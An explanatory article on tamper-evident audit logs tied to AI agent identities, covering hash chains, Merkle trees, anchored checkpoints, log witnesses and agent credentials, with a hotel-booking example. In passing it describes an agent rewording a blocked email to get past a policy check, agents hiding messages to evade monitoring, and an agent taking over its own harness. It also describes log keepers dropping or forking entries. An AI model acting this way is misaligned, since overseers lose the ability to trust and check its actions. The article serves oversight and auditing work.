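# Tamper-evident audit logs tied to AI agent identities, and what checking arrivals against actions can reveal

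## What is compared when an agent's arrival is checked against its actions?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act through tools, for example to send email or call a web service, with little step-by-step direction. When an agent enters a website or another shared system, that system can record which identity it let in, and someone can keep a log of what the agent then did. A log is tamper-evident if it is built so that readers can detect later changes, even though it cannot prevent them. If each log entry also identifies the agent that acted, an auditor can compare the recorded arrivals with the logged actions and look for entries in either record that have no match in the other. A missing match may reveal that someone left an action out of the log, or that an agent acted without being admitted.

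In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room for two nights. At 10:02 a booking site admits the agent under the identifier agent-17, opens a session for it, and allows it to search and to make one booking of up to 300 euros. The agent runs eleven searches, books a room for 240 euros and leaves at 10:09. Three records of the visit may now exist.

| Record | Writer | Contents for this visit |
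|---|---|---|
| Arrival record | The booking site | Identity agent-17; time 10:02; session 5540; permission to search and to make one booking of up to 300 euros |
| Action log | Usually the software that runs the agent | Eleven searches and one booking at 240 euros, under session 5540 |
| Record of effects | The booking site | One reservation and one payment of 240 euros, under session 5540 |

The arrival record and the action log should show the same identity and session, and the actions should fall within the permissions that the site gave on arrival. Each reservation in the site's records should also match a booking in the log, and vice versa. If the site holds two reservations from session 5540 and the log shows one, either the agent made a booking that its log lacks or someone else got hold of the session. If the log shows a booking that the site has no record of, the log entry may be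 invented, or the site may have lost the order.

The third record is the one most often missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that by default the agent's side writes the log and nothing else records every action, so the log has no independent counterpart. A record is independent if neither the agent nor the organisation running the agent controls whoever writes it. The booking site's list of reservations meets this test, but it covers only what happened on that site.

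### Who takes part in a visit

The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the travel assistant is the operator, and the booking site is the platform, which the agent enters and acts in. The harness sits between the AI model and the platform. It is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the harness then feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. The agent's own log omits anything the harness doesn't record during this loop.

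These roles can merge, as when someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both principal and operator. There can also be more parties involved, and then the arrival record covers less of what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent passes a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on. The log records the second agent's call but doesn't mention the first agent, so an investigator can see who made the call but cannot tell from the log who started the task.

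The idea of joining identities to logs took shape in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposed three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers would travel with an agent's requests, for instance in the header of a web request, and could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer (the paper's word for the operator). Real-time monitoring would flag harmful behaviour as it happened, without needing to store it. Activity logs would preserve an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues expected both deployers and the providers of outside services to keep such logs. They noted that a deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a service provider sees only what reaches its own service. A comparison of their logs can therefore cover only what both can see.

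The 2024 paper did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, partly because a detailed log of an agent can amount to a detailed log of its user. It also described agents that "sometimes struggle to perform even simple tasks". By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found companies using agents to write code, do research and answer customers. They also found consumers' own agents starting to appear as "users" of other companies' services.

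### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a fixed-length string, called a hash, that serves as a short fingerprint of the message. The same message always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the message gives a very different one. With one hash function from 1992, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins b89c551c, but changing "dog" to "cog" makes it begin 60983bb8. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the functions in its Secure Hash Standard secure because it is infeasible to find a message that matches a given fingerprint, or two different messages that share one. Someone who records a log's fingerprint on Monday can therefore compute the fingerprint of the same entries on Friday and learn whether even one character has changed. The Monday fingerprint must be kept out of reach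 of anyone who might edit the log, since that person could otherwise replace both.

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a matching hash is evidence that a file existed in a particular form by the time somebody recorded its hash, and that nobody has changed it undetected since. The match does not establish who wrote the file, whether the writer had authority, or whether the contents are true.

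A digital signature also links a log entry to its writer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has two related keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and may publish the public key. To sign an entry, the signer's software typically computes the entry's hash and then uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the entry or signed it with a different private key. Because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, the signer cannot easily disown the entry later. However, a thief who copies an agent's private key can sign entries that pass every check, so a valid signature shows which key was used but identifies the key's owner only while nobody else has that key.

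### Integrity and completeness

A diary has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the author wrote them. It can still lack completeness, which means recording everything that happened. If the author did something embarrassing one Tuesday and wrote nothing that day, a handwriting expert could confirm who wrote every page without learning what happened on Tuesday.

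Hashes and signatures protect a log's integrity by revealing later changes, but they can't expose an entry that was false when it was written. Zhao borrows two other terms from financial auditing. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means that every event was recorded. A log can have integrity and still lack either of these.

Zhao gives a short proof that no cleverer reading of the log can fill the gap. The audited party in the proof is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes and may sign its own log, and it may leave actions out, though by assumption it never invents any. The rule under audit requires a valid permission for every email. Now consider two possible histories:

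- The agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission, and logs both.
- The agent sends *a* and *b* with permission and *c* without it, and logs only *a* and *b*.

The log is identical in both histories, including every hash and signature. Any procedure that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both, yet the agent kept the rule in one history and broke it in the other. Whether that verdict is "compliant" or "violation", it would be wrong for one of them, so the auditor can only report that the log does not settle the question. A mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass, run by people outside the audited party, would have an entry for *c*, which would let the auditor distinguish the histories. Zhao assumes that such a gateway records accurately and that the audited party cannot alter its entries, and the proof's practical usefulness depends on how well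 those assumptions hold.

The same paper uses records invented for teaching, not taken from a real agent, to show what a second and third writer add. In the example, a firm lets an agent email documents to outsiders only under a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorisation server. A signed-in person must approve each grant, which must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. The agent's log named the grant. Because three separate writers agree, the auditor can conclude that the email met the rule.

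For another email, the agent's log contains only a click on a confirmation button in the agent's own chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period, that one email contradicts the firm's claim that a person approves every such message. Whoever clicked may well have meant to approve the email, but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and the firm's policy requires a grant. In the hotel visit, the arrival record likewise keeps the agent's permissions where the agent cannot rewrite them.

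Entries also need enough detail for anyone to compare them. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent called a database, but not the query it sent or the data it got back. Counting the entries would reveal nothing missing, but nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. In the hotel visit, a log line reading only "booking made" would match both a reservation for 240 euros and one for 2,400.

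### Concealment, faults and lost data

An agent may take a step that its principal or operator has forbidden, and a gap in the log would hide it. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check blocking an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, a reader cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or one the agent reworked to get past the check. Reid and colleagues say organisations should plan for failures that include agents evading monitoring by hiding messages to one another inside ordinary communication.

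The operator may have told its customers that a person approves every email, and leaving unapproved emails out of the log protects that claim. Because the operator also controls the harness, it can prevent an entry from being written. If an outsider uses stolen credentials, the platform's arrival record will correctly show which credential it accepted but wrongly suggest who used it, and the rightful agent's log will have no matching session. The comparison helps an honest operator in this case because the unmatched arrival may be its first sign of the theft. The keeper of the log, who may be the operator, one of its employees or a storage company, can delete or alter entries afterwards to cover a mistake or help a client. Tamper-evidence works mainly against the keeper, because the other parties can act before there is an entry to protect.

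Many gaps have no such motive. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in a single reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for one call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's argument. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because their test environment kept a separate account of the traffic between harness and model. This rate shouldn't be applied to harnesses in general. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with that separate account, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of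 those came from SWE-agent.

Correctly recorded data can also be lost later. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, the firm loses an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving to new storage, so no grant survives for an email sent in that hour. Zhao counts the loss as a fault in record-keeping and leaves the email's status undecided, since the person may have approved it in the missing hour. Treating every missing permission as a violation would mean finding people at fault because a file transfer failed.

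In the hardest of Zhao's examples, the agent's log is signed, its hashes are in order, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that its harness does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Although the server holds no grant for the fourth email, Zhao declines to call it a violation by the agent without further evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program connected to send it.

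## How can an outsider tell that a log has not been altered?

An auditor who saved a log's hash on Monday can check on Friday that the same entries are still in it. But an agent's log keeps growing, and rehashing the whole file after every action soon becomes slow. A common design avoids this by computing each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the logging software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the entries, H for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed constant c₀, such as a row of zeros, and continues as follows:

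- c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ e₁)
- c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ e₂)
- in general, cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so changing one comma in the first entry changes all the later hashes. To check the log, a reader starts from c₀, recomputes the hashes in order and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose the travel company from the hotel example keeps a ten-entry log of its agent's work and later changes the fourth entry. If it changes nothing else, the c₄ that a reader computes will differ from the stored c₄, and the check will fail. But the company can also use the hash function to recompute c₄ through c₁₀ and store the new values, so that every link in the log is correct. The final hash will then differ from the old c₁₀, but a reader who never saw the old value cannot detect the change.

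Removing the end of the log takes even less work. If the company wants to hide a booking recorded in the eighth of ten entries, it can delete the last three. No hash depends on a later entry, so the remaining seven still form a valid chain ending in c₇, and nothing in the file shows that any entries are missing.

A checkpoint exposes both changes. It is the log's length and latest hash at a given moment, held by someone other than the log's keeper. If the booking site holds a checkpoint of ten entries with hash c₁₀, the travel company must produce ten entries that lead to c₁₀, and if the hash function is secure, it cannot feasibly find any except the originals. The shortened log has too few entries, and the edited log has the wrong final hash. But a checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when someone took it. If the site's last checkpoint dates from the sixth entry, the company can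 still drop everything after that without the site detecting it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested how well a hash chain detects tampering without a checkpoint. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry stores its hash. The 90 per cent detection rate holds only if the tamperer leaves the later hashes unchanged. A log keeper who recomputed them could edit any entry without breaking the chain.

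Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log's entries on four levels. The second column below gives their definitions. The third column, which is not part of their scale, shows what the keeper could still do if nobody else held a checkpoint.

| Level | Protection | What the keeper could still do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to check the entries | Change anything |
| 1: append-only | Entries cannot be deleted or reordered, but no hash ties them together | Change the contents of an entry, or anything at all if the keeper can bypass the storage rules |
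| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Recompute the links, or cut off the end |
| 3: signed | Signatures on entries or batches let a third party check them without relying on the original system | Sign a rewritten log, if the keeper has the signing key, or cut off the end |

A log can therefore reach the highest level and still lose its last three entries without anyone noticing. Most agent systems have far less protection. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Added delay is unlikely to be the main reason. They report on Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy, and writes signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

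### Merkle trees

Checking a chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that one booking is in the log, an auditor needs a hash or an entry for every later step up to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof by combining hashes in pairs. Here is a tree for a log of eight entries:

```
                     root
             /                 \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
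     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hash of each entry. Each hash above that row is the hash of the two below it joined together, so h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4). Real designs also label entries and branches differently so that nobody can pass off a branch as an entry. The root depends on all eight entries, and a checkpoint of this log consists of the number of entries (eight) and the root.

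Suppose an auditor holds that checkpoint and wants to know whether the third entry is in the log. The keeper sends the entry and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Hash the entry to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compare it with the checkpoint.

If the roots match, the entry was in the log when the checkpoint was taken. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the length of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, such as SHA-256 produces, the proof for any one entry is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

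The auditor can also check whether the keeper has rewritten the log between two checkpoints. Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and has just received one for eight. In the six-entry log, a fixed blank value stood in for h78 because the seventh and eighth entries did not exist yet. The keeper now sends a consistency proof, which consists of h1234, h56 and h78. From the first two hashes and the blank, the auditor can recompute the old root as H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ blank)). Replacing the blank with h78 gives the new root. If both results match the checkpoints, the keeper has added entries without changing the first six. If the keeper had changed the second entry, h1234 would have changed too, and no single value of h1234 could give both roots.

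*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a log that supplies both kinds of proof. Clients submit events to a logger that nobody trusts, and auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, check the log. The logger signs a new checkpoint after each event. The client must pass this checkpoint to the auditors immediately, so that the client and the logger cannot later collude to rewrite the event. The auditors then demand proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that this step is essential, because a logger's operator who knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint can tamper freely with the events it covers. Auditors may check a random sample, since a logger that tampers regularly would soon be caught.

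They tested the design on four million events from 13 servers in their department, replayed 20 times to make a log of 80 million. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3,100 bytes. In a hash chain, the same proof would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The 3,100 bytes can't be compared directly with the 640 bytes above, because their system used 20-byte hashes and stored searchable information beside each one. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of events.

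On one processor core of a 2.4 GHz desktop chip, the logger accepted 1,750 events per second and spent 83 per cent of its time signing checkpoints. With signing moved elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500. The servers had produced about ten events per second, so writing the log was not a bottleneck, but producing proofs could be one. The logger supplied 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the disk, which an auditor investigating old agent sessions would need.

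The same tree can show that a search result is complete. In a bank's log, for example, each branch can carry a label giving the largest payment recorded beneath it. If an auditor asks for all payments above 10,000 euros, the keeper returns the matching entries and the labels of the branches it left out. Those labels are part of the hashes, so the auditor can check that no omitted branch contains a payment above that amount. If the branches in an agent's log carried session numbers in a similar way, the booking site could ask for every logged entry from session 5540 and check that the keeper had held none back.

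### Protecting entries written before a break-in

Some machines cannot send out checkpoints often enough. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for protecting logs on a machine that an intruder might later take over. The intruder cannot read entries written before the break-in, and cannot change or destroy them without detection.

The conference version of this work explains how. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere begin with a shared secret key, A₀. The machine uses its current key to compute a tag for each entry. Such a tag is a message authentication code, which resembles a signature except that the person checking it needs the same secret key as the writer. The tag covers the latest hash in a chain, and so covers all earlier entries as well. As Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on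 Untrusted Machines*, set out the rule, the machine then derives the next key by hashing the current one and erases the old key. Leaving out a fixed label in their formula, this is

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has written entry 500. The machine now holds A₅₀₁, and because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, the intruder cannot use it to recover A₅₀₀ or any earlier key. They therefore cannot compute a valid tag for a rewritten entry 480. They can delete entries 480 to 500, but they cannot write valid replacements. They also cannot make the log appear to have closed normally at entry 479, because the closing entry would need an erased key too. The trusted computer still has A₀ and can derive every later key from it, so it will find the damage when it next receives the log.

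The intruder does have A₅₀₁ and can derive every later key from it, so they can write anything from entry 501 onwards with valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the attacker has control. The protection of earlier entries is called forward security. If an agent took over the machine running its own harness halfway through a task, forward security would protect the entries up to the takeover, but later entries would be only as trustworthy as the agent.

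The machine should contact the trusted computer more often when its designers expect more frequent break-ins. If they expect one every minute, it should send its entries once or twice a minute. If a fast and reliable connection is always available, Schneier and Kelsey advise sending each entry to the trusted computer as soon as it is created, which makes the rest of the method unnecessary. Many agents work online and have such a connection, so their operators can often use this simpler approach.

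Forward security assumes that the machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it. An operator that intends to mislead from the start can keep a copy of A₀ and rewrite any entry. Crosby and Wallach object to the older approach for this reason. Their design treats the logger as untrusted from the first entry, so it relies on outside auditors instead of secret keys that the logger is supposed to erase.

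### How long the newest entries stay exposed

Whoever controls the log can rewrite its newest entries until someone else holds a checkpoint that covers them. The Agent Flight Recorder limits this period by publishing checkpoints at regular intervals. It records each action an agent proposes, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records where the agent's information, code and any delegated task came from.

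The recorder links these entries in a hash chain and divides them into batches, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call epochs. At the end of each batch it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root, Mₜ, with the result from the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

The recorder then anchors Rₜ by publishing it where the operator cannot withdraw it. It uses a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers copy and none can rewrite alone. Only 32-byte hashes go onto the blockchain, so the public sees none of the agent's actions. If someone removes a whole batch from the log, the next published hash no longer matches the log.

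The exposed period is the number of entries in a batch multiplied by the average time between entries. Smaller batches shorten it but require more payments to the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries from an agent that produces one per second. They compared the main network of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a cheaper network that bundles transactions and settles them on the main one.

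| Entries per batch | Exposed period | Cost on the main network | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The researchers projected these figures by measuring the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network, then assuming fees and a price for Ethereum's currency. But the networks differ by a factor of about 3,000, so moderate errors in the fees would not change which one an operator should choose.

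The assumption of one entry per second matters more. The agent in the hotel example took twelve actions in seven minutes, or one every 35 seconds. If a recorder served only that agent and anchored every 100 entries, the exposed period would be nearly an hour, and the agent would have left the site long before anyone outside held a checkpoint of its visit. Operators of slow agents would do better to anchor after a fixed time or at the end of each session.

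Recording added little delay. On artificial workloads, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a blockchain transaction. Each entry took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The researchers also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, the programming harness that Dai and colleagues tested, and the added delay was even smaller. Those runs contained only 38 events in total, so they are weak evidence of how a busy system would perform.

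The study did not test the blockchain against other ways of publishing a checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Two firms that have already agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain helps most when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on whom to trust. Even then, somebody has to watch for late anchors, because an operator can lengthen the exposed period by delaying the next one. Somebody also has to keep the entries, since the published hashes cannot restore a lost log.

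### Different histories for different readers

A keeper can also maintain two versions of a log. The travel company might show its customer a log with one booking and show the hotel's auditor a log with two. Each version can have correct hashes, valid signatures and its own series of checkpoints, so neither reader will find anything wrong. Researchers call this equivocation, or forking the log.

In the flight recorder's tests, hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of ten forks, while anchored checkpoints detected all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, because a fork's different entries produce a different root, and the blockchain holds only one root for each batch. The tests do confirm that inspecting one copy of a log more carefully will not reveal a second copy.

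Readers can expose a fork by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same length but different hashes, the keeper has shown two histories. If the lengths differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce if the histories have diverged. The keeper's signatures on both checkpoints are then evidence against it. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors share checkpoints with each other, or that the keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

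But a traveller and a hotel's auditor may never be in contact, so a log witness makes the comparison for them in advance. The keeper sends the witness each new checkpoint with a proof that it extends the last one the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, then signs and stores the checkpoint. Readers accept only checkpoints that a witness has signed. If the keeper later offers a different history, an honest witness refuses to sign it. The witness receives only hashes, which reveal nothing about the traveller's bookings and do not show whether the entries are true.

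A single witness could conspire with the keeper, so readers may require several signatures. Suppose they accept a checkpoint only if at least four of five named witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the keeper could get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least three witnesses dishonestly signed both.

Organisations that don't trust each other can also act as witnesses for one another. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that neither can later change its earlier entries undetected. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) similarly extends tamper-evident histories across services that distrust one another. The end of an agent's visit is a natural time for such an exchange. When session 5540 closes, the travel company could give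 the booking site a checkpoint of its action log and receive one of the site's records in return. If the two later disagreed about the visit, neither could alter its checkpointed records undetected.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known public use of these methods is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a certificate to confirm that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 attackers compromised one of these companies, DigiNotar, and used it to issue malicious certificates. A bank named on such a certificate would have had no simple way to find out.

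Google engineers proposed a remedy in 2012, and the standard for Certificate Transparency followed in 2013. A certificate authority now submits each new certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed time, currently 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and Firefox require certificates to come with these timestamps. The logs use Merkle trees like those in Crosby and Wallach's design, as Nordberg noted in *Auditable logs?* (2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list. Outside auditors can therefore check that entries have only been added to a log, and compare the roots that different readers received.

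The proofs show that the log is intact, but not whether a certificate is legitimate. To check that, domain owners compare the log with their own orders. Monitoring services scan the logs and email an owner when a certificate for its domain appears. If the owner has no record of ordering it, either a colleague forgot to mention an order or someone has obtained a certificate that they should not have. This is the same kind of comparison as matching an agent's arrivals against its actions, with the owner's orders as the second record.

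Browser enforcement has mattered as much as the cryptography. In June 2016, after Symantec was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Chrome began requiring all new Symantec certificates to be logged. It extended the rule to every certificate authority in April 2018. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but most people's browsers will reject it.

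No general rule requires an agent's action to be logged before it is accepted. A booking site takes a hotel order whether or not anyone has logged it, so an unlogged order still goes through and the log stays valid without it. The site could adopt the browsers' approach and refuse any order without a signed timestamp from a log it trusts.

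## How is a log entry tied to one particular agent?

If a booking site accepted only orders with a signed timestamp from a trusted log, the timestamps would show that somebody had logged each order, but not which agent had placed it. Each log entry also needs an agent identifier that no other program can use. The log's designer first has to decide what counts as one agent.

### What "the same agent" can mean

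The travel company's assistant books a room for a traveller on Monday. Overnight the company switches to a newer AI model and restarts the program, and on Tuesday the assistant books another room for the same traveller. Whether the same agent made both bookings depends on what the log identifies.

| What the log identifies | Same agent on both days? | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
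| Model | No | Which other actions came from a model that turned out to be faulty |
| Configuration: the model with its instructions and tools | No | Whether a change of model, instructions or tools preceded a problem |
| Running instance: one started copy of the program | No | What happened during a single run |
| Key | Yes, if the new copy kept the old key | Which entries came from one signing key |
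| Principal's account | Yes | On whose behalf the agent acted |

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies software that intercepts an agent's actions, decides whether each may go ahead, and issues a signed receipt. The software must tie each action to identities at several levels. For the hotel booking they would be:

- the human principal: the traveller
- the service identity: the account that the travel company uses at the booking site
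- the agent identity: this running copy of the assistant
- the session: 5540
- the role and privileges at that moment: searching, and one booking of up to 300 euros

The software must check these identities against a trusted source and check whether they have been revoked. If it cannot verify them, it must refuse or flag the action. It must also record the identity when the agent requests the action, so that if a person approves the booking an hour later, the receipt still shows which session requested it.

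Errico's own example of an action includes a person, a service account and a session, but not the agent instance or its privileges. A receipt with only the first three would not meet the specification. The required levels also leave out the model and the configuration, so Monday's and Tuesday's receipts could meet the specification without showing that the company had changed the model.

An identity credential can carry that information instead. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used sign-in standard, includes a sample credential that is valid for 24 hours and lists the model, its version, the provider, the running instance and the user who delegated the task. If a log entry refers to such a credential, an investigator can look up the model later, provided somebody keeps the credential after it expires.

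### One booking, from credential to log entry

Many agents have no credentials of their own. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one service act for a user at another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that one service will use the permission at only one other. According to *AI Identity* (2026), agents break both assumptions, since they may act long after the person has left and may call several services in one task. Operators who apply OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a long-lived key with broad powers. If an agent booking a trip reuses the traveller's token, the booking site's arrival record shows the traveller but not that software made the visit.

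South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose separate credentials for the user, the agent, and the permission that connects them. With their tokens, the hotel booking could go as follows:

1. The traveller signs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users to other websites, and registers the agent there. One token now describes the traveller. Another describes the agent, with a unique identifier and perhaps its capabilities and limits.
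2. The traveller signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two tokens, the permissions and an expiry time. Nobody can attach the permissions to a different agent without invalidating the signature.
3. At 10:02 the agent presents the tokens to the booking site, which checks them. Because anyone who had copied the tokens could present them too, the site also sends a new random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. A signature from an earlier visit would cover a different number and fail the check. The site then opens session 5540 and stores the agent's public key in the arrival record.
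4. At 10:07 the agent books the room. The harness writes a log entry and signs it with the agent's key.

The random number is a common precaution against copied tokens and isn't particular to this proposal. The finished entry might look like this:

```
agent           agent-17
public key      fingerprint 7c1e...
session         5540
grant           884: search; one booking, at most 300 euros
action          book room, two nights, 240 euros
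time            10:07
previous hash   e09b...
signature       covers every line above
```

Nobody can move this booking to another session or swap its grant for a broader one without the private key. If the entry had no session number, the travel company could use one logged booking to explain two separate visits. If it left out the grant, an auditor could not tell whether 240 euros was within the agent's limit.

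The wording of the grant also matters because, as South and colleagues warn, people and models can interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently. They recommend that a model translate the user's instructions into structured rules about which resources the agent may use, and that the user review those rules before they take effect. An auditor can check a payment against a 300-euro limit with simple arithmetic, but people may disagree about whether a booking followed the instruction to "book somewhere reasonable."

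In this proposal the agent's owner controls its keys, so the owner can sign any entry in the agent's name, including one for a booking that never happened. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) addresses the same problem with researchers who report their own results. It requires an independent service with no stake in the outcome to hold the signing key, because researchers who held the key could create any attestations they wanted.

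### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth requires less of a website than that procedure, which a site can use only if it supports several new tokens. The operator of an automated visitor publishes its public keys at an address on its own website, and the visitor's software signs each request using HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The request also includes the location of the keys, so the receiving site can fetch the right one and check the signature.

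A valid signature ties the request to whoever runs the website that lists the key. The booking site's arrival record could therefore identify the travel company, but not the traveller. It could identify the running copy of the assistant only if the company gave each copy its own key. Under the 2025 drafts, a visitor could sign little more than the receiving site's domain name and a validity period, so the signature did not have to cover the order itself. The scheme identifies only visitors that choose to sign.

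The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025. The group's documents were still drafts at the end of that year.

### Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a separate program that holds an agent's keys, signs the agent's calls to outside services, and records those calls. The design adapts passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. A passkey is a private key that works for only one website and usually stays on the user's phone or computer. The user must make a gesture, such as touching a fingerprint reader, each time they use the passkey.

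An agent working overnight cannot provide a fingerprint. Instead, the authenticator creates a separate key for each service, preferably in a security chip that never releases it. A person then uses their own passkey to sign a mandate that names the new key. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Each call the authenticator signs also includes the key's level of protection.

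To book the hotel room, the agent asks for the action and the following happens:

1. The harness reads the site's address from the live network connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model cannot supply a different address, so text planted on a web page cannot trick it into using the booking site's key at a fake site.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate. If bookings need fresh approval, it sends a description of this one booking to the traveller's phone.
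3. The authenticator signs the site's address, a new random number from the site, the action, a hash of the mandate, and a counter that rises with every signature. It also signs a flag showing whether a person approved this particular action.
4. The site checks all of this and issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key.

The authenticator writes a record each time it signs or refuses. The record names the agent, the person whose mandate applied, the action, its target and the decision. The authenticator signs these records with a dedicated key that the agent cannot reach, and links them in a hash chain. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent rewrote a blocked email and tried again. If the authenticator had done the blocking, a reader of the log would see the first attempt.

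Every signed call also includes the latest hash in the chain, which the booking site can keep as it would a checkpoint. The authenticator registers hashes with a transparency service, which is a log run by another party. The service returns receipts for the entries it accepts.

Ganesan argues that the authenticator sees every action that touches a service, because each call with a credential needs the authenticator's signature. This holds only for credentials the authenticator manages. If the agent finds an old password in a file and signs in with it, the authenticator has nothing to sign and writes no record. Even when there is a record, it shows whether the authenticator allowed the action, not whether the action succeeded. If a hotel sells its last room a second before the agent tries to book it, the authenticator may record an allowed booking even though the hotel has no reservation.

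Some actions, such as editing a file on the same computer, need no credential. The harness can report them to the authenticator, which labels them "runtime-reported" ("runtime" is the paper's word for the harness). An auditor who sees this label knows that the agent's own side supplied the information and that the authenticator's signature does not independently confirm it.

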